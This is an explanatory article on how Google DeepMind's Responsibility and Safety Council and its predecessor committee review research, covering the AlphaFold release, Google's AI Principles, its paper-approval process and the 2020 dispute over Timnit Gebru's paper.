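# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its role in research publication

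## What the council is and how pre-publication review works

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is an internal review body at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google created in 2023 by merging its Google Brain research group with the London company DeepMind. The council checks the laboratory's work against Google's AI Principles, which Google published in 2018 and revised in 2025. Most public information about the council comes from Google.

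In March 2026 Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described the council as a "longstanding internal review group" co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. It said the council "evaluates Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations" against the AI Principles, "advising and partnering with" research and product teams on the work the company expects to have the most impact. The council works with a separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, on extreme risks from future artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a slide presentation by the laboratory's head of product policy and partnerships, gave almost the same description of the council but did not name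 the co-chairs. Google DeepMind still named both as co-chairs on 24 November 2026, after Google had moved the responsibility team out of the laboratory.

In these descriptions, "research" could mean a proposal, a running experiment or a finished manuscript, and "evaluates" does not indicate what happens if the council objects. A reader of the website cannot tell whether the council reviews papers before publication or whether it could block one.

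### Reviewing a paper before it appears

Pre-publication review is an organization's check of a paper, its code or its data before they become public. Inside a company, the reviewers usually work for the same employer as the authors. In peer review, by contrast, a journal or conference asks independent specialists whether the work is valid, new and significant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which high-risk organizations would have to submit their results to outside verification authorities before publishing.

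Review can begin before a manuscript exists. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, pointed out in its 2007 guidance, *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, that findings also reach people through seminars, posters and funding applications. The guidance therefore asks researchers to think about misuse from the design of a project onward. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that DeepMind helped to found, recommends early review because a team can still change its plans. Some of a review body's influence will therefore not appear in decisions about papers.

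In an invented example, a team at a company laboratory has trained a model that reads the sequence of a viral protein and ranks the mutations most likely to help the virus evade human antibodies. Vaccine designers could use the ranking to decide which variants to prepare for, but someone could also use it to try to make a more dangerous virus. Biologists call such research "dual-use". The team hopes to release a manuscript, the training code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a table of several thousand mutations, whose effects a university partner measured using blood from hospital patients.

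The table may worry a reviewer more than the prose does. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) gathered early evidence that the abilities of biology models depend heavily on data about viruses. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, noticeably lowered its scores on virus benchmarks. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly on human viruses after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. When some of the same authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five tiers of control for biological data, with no restrictions on the lowest tier, which covers the vast majority of the data. The invented table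 would probably fall in the second-highest tier, for data that could teach a model about immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people. The tiers are preliminary, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

Reviewers have roughly five choices: let the team publish, ask for edits, have the team omit code or data, delay the paper, or reject it. NSABB's guidance groups much the same options by content, timing and distribution, and treats any restriction as a rare exception.

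Publication often involves some editing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little biology training match or exceed experts on some tasks. The paper argues that concealing this result would hide a fast-changing risk, and it presents aggregated results without operational detail. In 2012, the editors of two scientific journals chose to print modified versions of two papers on influenza experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). For the invented paper, an edit might remove a passage about which mutations work best together.

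Omission withholds some of a paper's materials but keeps its argument intact. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, releases two paired examples and places the full set of 107 evaluations under restricted access.

Microsoft both delayed publication and withheld some material. Its researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the screening software used by DNA synthesis companies missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the project began in late 2023, and the team spent ten months working confidentially with partners on ways to find and fix the weaknesses. It published the problem in a *Science* paper in October 2025, only after the fixes were in wide use. The sensitive data and code went to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. People who want access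 must state who they are and what they intend to do, and those approved by an expert committee sign a usage agreement. The journal took part in the decision to withhold material, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

Refusal is the hardest of the five outcomes to study because a refused paper usually leaves no trace outside the organization. Readers can notice a missing dataset, and a late paper may include dates that show the delay. Public examples therefore lean toward the milder outcomes.

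### Four grounds for holding a paper back

Reviewers may object for quite different reasons, and the invented paper raises four kinds at once.

Hazard grounds are reasons for withholding or changing a paper because its contents could help someone cause harm. Here they apply to the ranking, the weights and the table. Following NSABB's questions, a careful reviewer would ask whether the information is new, whether a person could misuse it directly or would need other ingredients, how much skill misuse would take, and whether countermeasures exist.

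Ethical grounds concern wrongs done to people, either in how the team did the work or by releasing it. For example, the hospital patients may have agreed to give blood for their own treatment and never heard of a mutation study. Legal grounds concern duties that a court or regulator could enforce. The university's contract might forbid sharing the measurements, and privacy law might protect the patients' records even if nobody thought releasing them would wrong the patients.

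Commercial grounds for withholding or delaying a paper are that it could help competitors or hurt the company's products. For example, the training code might contain a method that rival laboratories lack, and the company might hope to sell drug makers access to the model.

All four grounds can lead to the same remedy, so an outside reader may not be able to tell which one applied. Leaving out the code and the table might satisfy the biosecurity adviser, the ethicist, the lawyer or the head of product, and the published paper would look the same whoever had insisted on it. Partnership on AI acknowledged this problem in 2021, writing that there may be legitimate worries about harm, but that they are "difficult to distinguish" from a company's efforts to protect its intellectual property.

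Some outward signs help distinguish hazard grounds from commercial ones. A narrow omission, with a way for qualified outsiders to get the missing material, fits hazard grounds well, as does a delay that ends once a defence is in place. Microsoft's arrangement had all of these features. A delay that ends on the day of a product launch fits commercial grounds better, as does a licence that lets almost anyone download a model but bars them from making money with it. These signs are not proof, because a company can have both motives and announce the more creditable one.

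### Degrees of power

"Review" can mean anything from a friendly comment to a final refusal, so the table separates four degrees of power over a paper. These are working definitions that Google does not use.

| Degree | What the body can do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Give an opinion that authors and managers may ignore | A rule to that effect, or a paper that went out against the advice |
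| Attaching conditions | Require changes before release, but not stop a paper whose authors comply | A binding rule, or correspondence showing that release waited on a change |
| Approving | Give or withhold a sign-off that every paper in its remit needs, though a more senior person can overrule a refusal | A procedure that makes the sign-off compulsory, or papers that sat waiting for it |
| Vetoing | Refuse release, with nobody in the organization able to overrule it | A rule that excludes appeal, or a paper that stayed unpublished against the wishes of senior managers |

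Most of this evidence can come only from written rules or from a disagreement. If a body supported publishing every paper it saw and the company published them all, that record would be consistent with every row of the table. Even a disagreement may end without providing the evidence. In the dispute over the influenza papers, for example, NSABB first recommended redacting parts of the research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript. As Partnership on AI noted, nobody found out whether the original recommendation would have held.

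Ibrahim co-chairs the council and is also the laboratory's chief operating officer, a position that may allow her to stop a paper without the council. If a paper went unpublished after the council discussed it, an outsider would still need to know whether she had acted as co-chair or as chief operating officer.

The council's power over papers may also differ from its power over models or projects. In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google (2025) called the council Google DeepMind's "governance body". It wrote that the council gives "feedback and guidance" while a model is in development, and that "RSC decisions inform releases". Feedback and guidance are advice. "Decisions" suggests more authority, although "inform" implies that somebody else has the last word. This description concerns the release of models and can't be assumed to apply to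 papers, where different people may decide.

### What the sources can prove

Evidence about the council comes mainly from four kinds of source, and they are good for different things.

Company statements are the best evidence for simple facts, such as the council's existence, its chairs and its official remit, because Google puts its name to them and staff would notice a glaring error. They are weak evidence of how much power the council has. A company has reason to make its safety body look serious, but also to avoid promising that the body can stop anything, and a phrase like "advising and partnering" suits both purposes. Belias's slides and the two copies of the website repeat the same statement, so they don't count as three confirmations. The November 2026 copy may mean that King remained co-chair after the reorganization, or only that the page was out of date.

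Model reports are the technical reports and model cards that a company publishes alongside a new model. They are more specific, since they can place a review at a particular stage in a named model's development. But they normally accompany models that the company released, so they provide little evidence of what effect a refusal by the council would have had. They are also weak evidence about papers, for the reason already given.

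Job advertisements address applicants, so their writers have less reason to polish the company's image. Google's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind*, which a jobs site reposted in 2026, lists duties that include leading "ethics and safety reviews of projects" and frequently presenting project assessments to the council. This is decent evidence that staff routinely prepare cases for the council, but it doesn't show what the council does with them. The advertisement also describes only the work the company plans to give someone, and it mentions projects rather than papers.

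News of a blocked paper or an internal dispute is most likely to come from press accounts based on unnamed staff, because the company has little reason to publicize either. Readers cannot check who is speaking, what they saw or whether they hold a grudge. Staff may also blame the wrong people in good faith, since an author whose manager says no may not know whether the objection came from the council, a lawyer or a product team. Such accounts are more credible when several people independently describe the same event, when a reporter has seen documents, or when the company confirms the facts and disputes only the motive. Reports of opinion support narrower conclusions. For example, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported "internal concerns" that the move could make the responsibility team less independent. This is evidence of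 worry inside the company before the change took effect, but it cannot establish that the team later lost any independence.

A written procedure would be more informative than all four kinds of source combined, but companies seldom publish one. Partnership on AI observed in 2021 that firms rarely make the details of their internal reviews public, and suggested that authors might disclose any corporate edits to their papers. Public bodies have been more open. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, published a description of its own dual-use committee, *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) Committee*, which covers pre-publication review and members' duties, and says that in some circumstances authors should modify a paper or not publish it. Repeated web searches found no charter, terms of reference or minutes for Google DeepMind's council, and no count of the papers it has seen,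 changed or stopped.

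## DeepMind's review committee and the AlphaFold release, 2018–2022

The most detailed public account of how DeepMind reviewed its own research is *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). It describes an Institutional Review Committee (IRC) that met every two weeks to evaluate "DeepMind projects, papers, and collaborations". The company's current description of the Responsibility and Safety Council has "research" in place of "papers", so the 2022 wording is useful because it explicitly includes publications in the reviewers' remit. The account appeared on DeepMind's own website, and one of its five authors was Lila Ibrahim, now co-chair of the council.

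The IRC had a rotating membership of machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported that these members found ways to spread the benefits of a technology, suggested research and applications "to change or slow", and identified projects that needed outside advice. They did not explain whether a team could ignore the committee's suggestions, who chaired it, or who settled disagreements.

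They also left out how papers reached the committee. A committee that meets every two weeks holds about 26 meetings a year, which is probably too few to discuss every paper from a large research laboratory. Somebody must have chosen which papers the committee would discuss, and that person or team may have had as much influence over ordinary papers as the committee did.

### The Operating Principles

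The committee existed to put DeepMind's Operating Principles into practice. DeepMind set out the ten principles in the illustrations to the 2022 post, mostly as short headings. Six were commitments: social benefit; scientific excellence and integrity; safety and ethics; accountability to people; sharing knowledge responsibly; and diversity, equity and inclusion. In the other four, DeepMind said it would not pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, certain surveillance technologies, or technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

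Those four refusals closely follow the ones in Google's AI Principles of 2018. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that the Operating Principles had guided decisions since DeepMind was founded in 2010. That may be true of the ideas, but the wording is probably more recent, unless Google borrowed it from DeepMind.

The six commitments differ more from Google's. "Sharing knowledge responsibly," the principle most relevant to publication, has no counterpart among the headings of Google's seven objectives. It could support an argument that DeepMind has a duty to publish its results, or an argument for withholding some of them on biosecurity grounds. DeepMind does not appear to have published any guidance on how the committee should choose between those readings, so the AlphaFold case is the best available evidence of how the committee applied the principle.

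### When the committee began, and whether it became the council

The starting date of 2018 is fairly secure. Ibrahim (2022), in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, recalled that she joined DeepMind as chief operating officer that year and that one of her first initiatives was to formalise a "multidisciplinary leadership group" that advised on the risks and social impact of research. She waited until the group had met several times before giving it a name or a specific objective, because she wanted its members to talk candidly first. Ibrahim did not use the name IRC, but the description fits. "Formalising" also suggests that a looser group already existed when she arrived.

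Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, a letter to the British government dated 27 October 2023, provides a second way to work out the date. The company wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council had held regular review meetings "for more than five years", which means they began before the end of October 2018. The two accounts agree, but both come from the company, so they give each other only limited support.

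Ibrahim did not say what prompted the change, but a dispute over medical data is a plausible influence. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law through its work with DeepMind on an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. The regulator held the trust responsible and imposed no penalty on DeepMind. Wodecki (2022), in *AI Summit 2022*, reported that DeepMind's chief business officer, Colin Murdoch, was asked about the lessons of that case. He spoke of reviewing projects when they start and getting "the right eyes on the work", and mentioned the outside experts who had looked at AlphaFold. DeepMind had already set up a unit, separate from the committee, to do research and give advice on questions about AI and society. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* in October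 2017.

None of these sources states that DeepMind renamed the IRC as the council, so it is harder to establish whether they are the same body. The best evidence for a renaming is the company's claim that the council had been meeting for more than five years by October 2023. A council created after the merger with Google Brain earlier that year could not have met for that long, so the company must have been counting the IRC's meetings as the council's. Google DeepMind's website also calls the council "longstanding", a less precise version of the same claim.

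The new name seems to have become public some months after the merger. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), which drew on an email interview with Ibrahim that June, still referred to an "internal review committee" with the same mix of specialists and named the Operating Principles as the company's guide. By late October, the company was describing a council that helped uphold Google's AI Principles. The article helps date the change only if its description was current, and much of that description is so close to the 2022 post that the reporter or Ibrahim may have reused older text.

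The membership also looks different. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described rotating experts from many disciplines, while Google DeepMind in 2023 described a rotating set of senior leaders chosen to represent its teams and functions. But Ibrahim had already called the body a leadership group in May 2022, so the change may be only in the description. The council is most likely the old committee under a new name, with Google's principles in place of DeepMind's, though some rules may not have carried over. In particular, the statement that the reviewers evaluated "papers" is evidence about 2022 and doesn't establish whether the council kept that duty.

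### How DeepMind decided to release AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. The shape helps biologists see how a drug or vaccine might attach to the protein, but finding it by experiment can take years. TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution* described how Matt Higgins's team at the University of Oxford had spent years trying to get a clear picture of a protein on the surface of the malaria parasite. X-ray methods had produced only fuzzy images. AlphaFold provided a sharp view, and the team began testing new vaccines against the protein.

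DeepMind was considering how to release AlphaFold before it had a public result. In 2020 its researchers were preparing for the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have only recently worked out. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, it became clear during these preparations that AlphaFold might solve protein structure prediction. The company asked how the system could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. It recognised that it lacked strong expertise in many of the areas involved.

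DeepMind therefore consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. It approached these discussions cautiously, concerned about both accidents and deliberate misuse, and about what AlphaFold might make possible when combined with existing or future technologies.

The discussions persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold "would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because so many practical barriers would remain. A person who wanted to use a protein as a weapon would still face those barriers after looking up its shape. The conclusion applied only to AlphaFold, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues added that future advances would need separate, careful evaluation. Many of the specialists went further and argued strongly for free and widespread access, because they thought a tool relevant to so much of biology would do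 the most good that way.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, summarised the result a little differently, telling TIME in July 2022 that the assessment had found that the benefits "far outweigh any risks". That could be true even of a technology that made harm much easier, if its benefits were large enough. Under Google's AI Principles at the time, where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. If the specialists were right about the added risk, this test hardly applied to AlphaFold.

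Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), told reporters that he considered AlphaFold far less risky than an openly available algorithm for discovering drugs. Researchers at a drug discovery company had recently shown that small changes to their own algorithm made it generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX. Birney added that even if AlphaFold helped someone design a dangerous compound, it would also help the many scientists working on antidotes and vaccines. His institute was DeepMind's partner in the release, so he was not disinterested, but his reasoning can be assessed on its merits.

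#### Keeping the uncertain predictions

In the clearest change of plan, the outside experts persuaded DeepMind to include predictions that were likely to be wrong. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure, and DeepMind had at first considered leaving out predictions with low scores. Experimental biologists explained that reliable scores would let them decide when to trust a prediction and when to use another method.

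There was also a scientific reason to keep the low-confidence predictions that DeepMind had thought of discarding. Some proteins, or parts of them, have no fixed shape, and biologists call these "disordered". TNW reported that a low confidence score from AlphaFold is often a good sign of disorder. The released database prominently marks areas of high and low confidence.

DeepMind proposed omitting some predictions because it was concerned that people might rely on bad ones. Outside experts showed that labelling dealt with this concern better than omission, and their advice made the release larger. The proposal seems to have had nothing to do with misuse.

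#### What the committee endorsed

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that, based on this advice, the IRC "endorsed" a set of releases. The set included two papers in *Nature* and open source code, so that other researchers could run AlphaFold and improve on it. DeepMind soon added an online notebook where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure without installing the code.

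The release also included a free public database, which DeepMind built with EMBL-EBI. It opened in July 2021 with more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those of all human proteins, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. A year later it held more than 200 million, covering nearly every catalogued protein. The advisers had also warned that the release could widen gaps between well-funded and poorly funded fields. In response, DeepMind formed closer partnerships with groups such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which works on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

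It is unclear how much of this the committee considered at once. The list of endorsed releases groups the original papers with the notebook that came "soon after" and the 2022 expansion of the database. The committee may have approved the whole programme in 2021, reviewed it again at each stage, or agreed to a general approach and left the details to the AlphaFold team.

#### The missing viral proteins

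The release left out viral proteins, and DeepMind gave two explanations. Hassabis told TIME that the company had made some adjustments after the risk assessment to be "careful" with the structures of viral proteins. A spokesperson later clarified that DeepMind had excluded them for technical reasons, and repeated the experts' view that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm.

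If Hassabis was right, viral proteins are the only known part of the AlphaFold release that the company held back on hazard grounds. Such a precaution would have been reasonable, and the developers of Evo 2 later took a similar one. If the spokesperson was right, DeepMind removed nothing because of the risk assessment. The correction is somewhat more credible, because the spokesperson had time to check, while Hassabis was answering a question at a briefing. The correction also gave up a detail that made the company look prudent, but it spared DeepMind from having to explain why a harmless system needed precautions. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not mention viral proteins when they wrote about the release two months later, and the exclusion of those proteins cannot safely be counted as an example of the committee restricting a release.

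### How far the AlphaFold case can be taken

The case is good evidence that DeepMind considered misuse early, sought outside advice and changed at least one plan as a result. Anyone can see the labelled low-confidence regions in the database, but the evidence that DeepMind originally planned to omit them comes only from the company itself, including Ibrahim's 2023 account to TNW.

The account by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the committee. It uses "we" for whoever asked the questions, consulted the specialists and reconsidered the low-confidence predictions, and it mentions the IRC only once, as endorsing the result. That mention is equally consistent with the IRC having ordered the consultation and argued over the findings for months, or having heard a presentation from a well-prepared team and agreed with it.

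As far as the record shows, the committee did not refuse anything. The specialists favoured openness, the researchers wanted to publish, and the committee agreed with them, so its agreement does not show whether it could veto a release or only advise on one. The word "endorsed" slightly suggests official approval, but four months earlier Ibrahim, who put her name to both accounts, had written that the leadership group "advises". The safest reading is that in 2022 the committee was an advisory body whose support DeepMind thought worth reporting. It may have had more power, but DeepMind did not claim so.

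The committee considered a release that included two papers, but nothing indicates that its members read the manuscripts, asked for changes to the text or delayed submission to *Nature*. The specialists' recorded advice is about the predictions, the confidence scores and access to the system, which a reviewer could assess without reading a draft.

AlphaFold was also an unusual project. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described it as more complex than most of DeepMind's research and among its most rewarding projects, and a company explaining its review process will naturally choose a case that went well. Few papers have probably received advice from 30 outsiders. DeepMind did not name them, publish their advice or say how many worked on biosecurity. TIME described the whole group as experts in bioethics and security, which makes the security review sound larger than DeepMind's own list of fields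 suggests. Some of the group may also not have supported open access, since the statement is only that "many" argued for it.

The release conflicted little with the company's commercial interests. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, and according to TIME all of it came from selling AI to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It therefore had no outside sales of protein predictions to protect, and giving them away brought it much good publicity. Releasing a system that outside scientists wanted and the company hoped to sell would be a harder test, and AlphaFold 3 in 2024 was closer to that situation.

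Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in September 2022 that they knew of no misuse of AlphaFold. This is mildly reassuring, though anyone who used a free public database to plan harm would be unlikely to tell DeepMind. Hassabis told reporters that riskier systems in the future might need other forms of access, "not necessarily open sourcing everything". He was speaking about the whole research community and did not say who at DeepMind would make that choice.

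### Why review stayed inside the company

DeepMind described the members of the IRC as its own staff. People had proposed more independent arrangements from the time Google bought the company. In January 2014 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to establish an ethics board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. Google paid more than $500 million for the company, and such a promise was unusual in an acquisition of this kind. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described no role for that board in the AlphaFold decision.

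In 2019 Google tried getting company-wide advice from an external council on AI, which it closed on 4 April that year. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the company wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find different ways of getting outside opinions. DeepMind's consultation on AlphaFold the following year was one way of doing so, whether or not anyone planned it as a replacement for the council. The specialists advised only on that project and had no permanent role that would let them object to later ones.

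DeepMind's managers had meanwhile spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure to protect their most sensitive research, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. They wanted the kind of structure that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), that no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over.

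These details came from unnamed people, but DeepMind did not dispute the main point. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet over the years and still had operational autonomy. The spokesperson did not say who had ended the talks.

Neither DeepMind nor Google has said that the IRC was internal because these plans failed, and the committee was already meeting during the talks. The failures do explain why it had no stronger backing. An independent legal structure might have made a reviewer's objection binding on Google, but the IRC was a committee of employees and could stop a paper only while the managers above it were willing to accept the decision.

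On the same call, Hassabis said that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The Verge, citing the Journal's reporter Parmy Olson, identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's "highest review board". Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, already sat on it, and DeepMind said that Ibrahim would join. AlphaFold's public database opened about three months after the call. By then, two internal bodies could review DeepMind's work. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mentioned only the IRC, so it remains unknown whether Google's council also had to approve the release.

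## Google's AI Principles and company-wide research review, 2018–2025

While DeepMind's committee met in London, Google ran two review systems of its own, one that checked projects against the AI Principles and one that cleared papers for publication. Both applied to researchers at Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind.

### The 2018 principles

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after months of argument among its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. According to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned in May.

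The principles began with seven objectives for "AI applications": to benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the principles. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprinted the explanatory text, including the general test that the company would proceed where it believed that "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides".

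After the objectives, the principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy": those that cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance, and those that breach international law. DeepMind's Operating Principles ruled out the same four. Google allowed an exception only for the first kind, where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

These rules fit papers awkwardly, because a paper is not an application and publishing it is not quite deployment. Two passages come closest to covering publication. Google promised under scientific standards to "responsibly share AI knowledge" by publishing research, among other things, which is similar to DeepMind's own principle on sharing knowledge and equally open to interpretation. Google also said, under the last objective, that it would consider how unique a technology was, how large an impact its use would have, and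 how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use. A reviewer could ask the same about the invented paper on viral mutations, whose ranking would be easier to release if any laboratory could already produce it.

### The team that applied them

Jen Gennai founded a central Responsible Innovation team at Google in 2018 to put the AI Principles into practice. She had helped write the principles, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team began with about six full-time employees.

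In an update six months after the principles appeared, Google described three levels of review. The Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts from across Alphabet gave specialist advice, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews. One led to changes in research on visual speech recognition, which identifies what people are saying from video of their faces. Google said it had modified the work to explain how the technology could help people with disabilities and to describe limitations of the model that reduced the potential for misuse. This is a rare public example of a principles review changing research, though Google did not say whether the change was to a paper.

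The executive council was the Advanced Technology Review Council, the body that Hassabis told DeepMind's staff in 2021 would review their work. Google reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that the council had considered large language models that year. The council decided that research on them could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review.

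Google was fairly open about products it decided not to build. In 2019 a committee at Google Cloud, its corporate business, decided against building a tool to judge people's creditworthiness because it might treat women and minorities unfairly. The committee confirmed the decision in 2020, and Cloud later paused all custom work of that kind. On a separate Cloud committee that considered custom projects, four senior executives all had to agree. Some of Google's internal reviewers could therefore stop work the company might have sold, but these examples don't establish that reviewers had the same power over papers.

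Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a review of a research dataset before its release. Researchers had built the dataset from translated Wikipedia biographies to test whether translation software gets people's gender right. They applied for an AI Principles review themselves and asked for fairness testing. The reviewers examined their choice of sources and recommended publishing a data card, a structured description of how the team had made and tested the dataset. The researchers then decided to release the dataset. "Applied" and "recommended" suggest the review was at least partly voluntary and its result advisory, although Google was describing a case in which nobody seems to have disagreed.

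### How Google cleared papers

Papers went through a separate process, which staff called PubApprove. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, told staff in a December 2020 email that every paper they submitted outside the company needed internal review, and that reviewers often asked for changes and found some papers unsuitable for submission. He said the review required two weeks. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published his email in full.

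Eight current and former employees told Reuters that the standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, similarly wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review", as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported. Dean, however, wrote that the company aimed to rival peer-reviewed journals in the rigour of its reviews. Both may have been sincere, since Dean was describing an aim and Le Roux his experience with his own papers.

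### The dispute over the language-model paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several Google colleagues and outside academics, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. The paper surveyed the risks of large language models, arguing that they use a lot of energy, absorb racist and sexist language from training data too large for anyone to check, draw effort away from other kinds of AI, and make it easy to mislead people with fluent text. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind these models, and used one such model in its search engine.

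Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before starting it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* reported that she submitted it for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. Gebru's manager Samy Bengio and a subject expert approved it, according to a letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported on the letter but dated the approval to September.

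In November a more senior manager called Gebru to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. According to the employees' letter, the authors could instead remove their names. Gebru asked who had objected and what the authors could change. Her manager eventually read comments to her from a confidential document but didn't tell her who had written it.

Dean gave a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, and that somebody had approved it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. A "cross functional team" then reviewed it and found it fell short of Google's standard. He wrote that the paper had ignored research showing that large models could be much more efficient, and recent work on reducing their bias. He added, in a published statement quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research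 paper* (2020), that describing risks without pointing to ways of reducing them "misses the mark".

The dates in Vice's report support Dean's claim of short notice. The employees answered that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule, citing internal data showing that 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline.

The complaint about missing research is harder to judge. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and found that it had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and to measure their bias, though the draft argued that these efforts were not enough. Dean later said the paper cited an environmental figure that was wrong by a factor of nearly 100, and Gebru defended the citation. Even if Dean was right on every point, the authors could probably have fixed these faults. Bender said she was very open to adding references, and according to the employees'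 letter, the final version was not due for more than a month. Missing citations alone do not easily explain an order to retract the paper. But this does not show that managers wanted to protect Google's products, since they may have thought the whole argument was one-sided.

Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone Dean had consulted. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out, while Google said she had resigned. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her, and some outside computer scientists began refusing to review Google's papers for conferences.

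The case provides unusually good evidence of who held power over a paper at Google. Dean wrote that he and a fellow executive, Megan Kacholia, "ultimately made" the decision. The cross-functional team's role was therefore advisory, and an earlier approval did not bind the two executives. Neither side mentioned the Responsible Innovation team or the Advanced Technology Review Council, and the published arguments were about scholarship and procedure, not the AI Principles.

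The case also shows a limit to that power, because Google could withhold its name and control what its employees signed but could not stop a paper that also had university co-authors. A version of the paper appeared online in January 2021 with no Google affiliations. Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of the Ethical AI team, said that the company had ordered the removal of her name, and the paper listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors.

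### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters revealed another layer of review in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). On internal web pages, Google asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including analysis of faces or emotions, and systems that sort people by race, gender or political affiliation. Three employees said the policy had begun that June.

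The list contained dozens of subjects. Those Reuters named included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, insurance, location data, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. According to one internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Google's grounds for intervention were therefore partly ethical and legal, and partly commercial, since they included its reputation. Few of the subjects Reuters named suggest hazard grounds, because a paper about a subject such as China or the oil industry is much more likely to embarrass a company than to help someone make a weapon.

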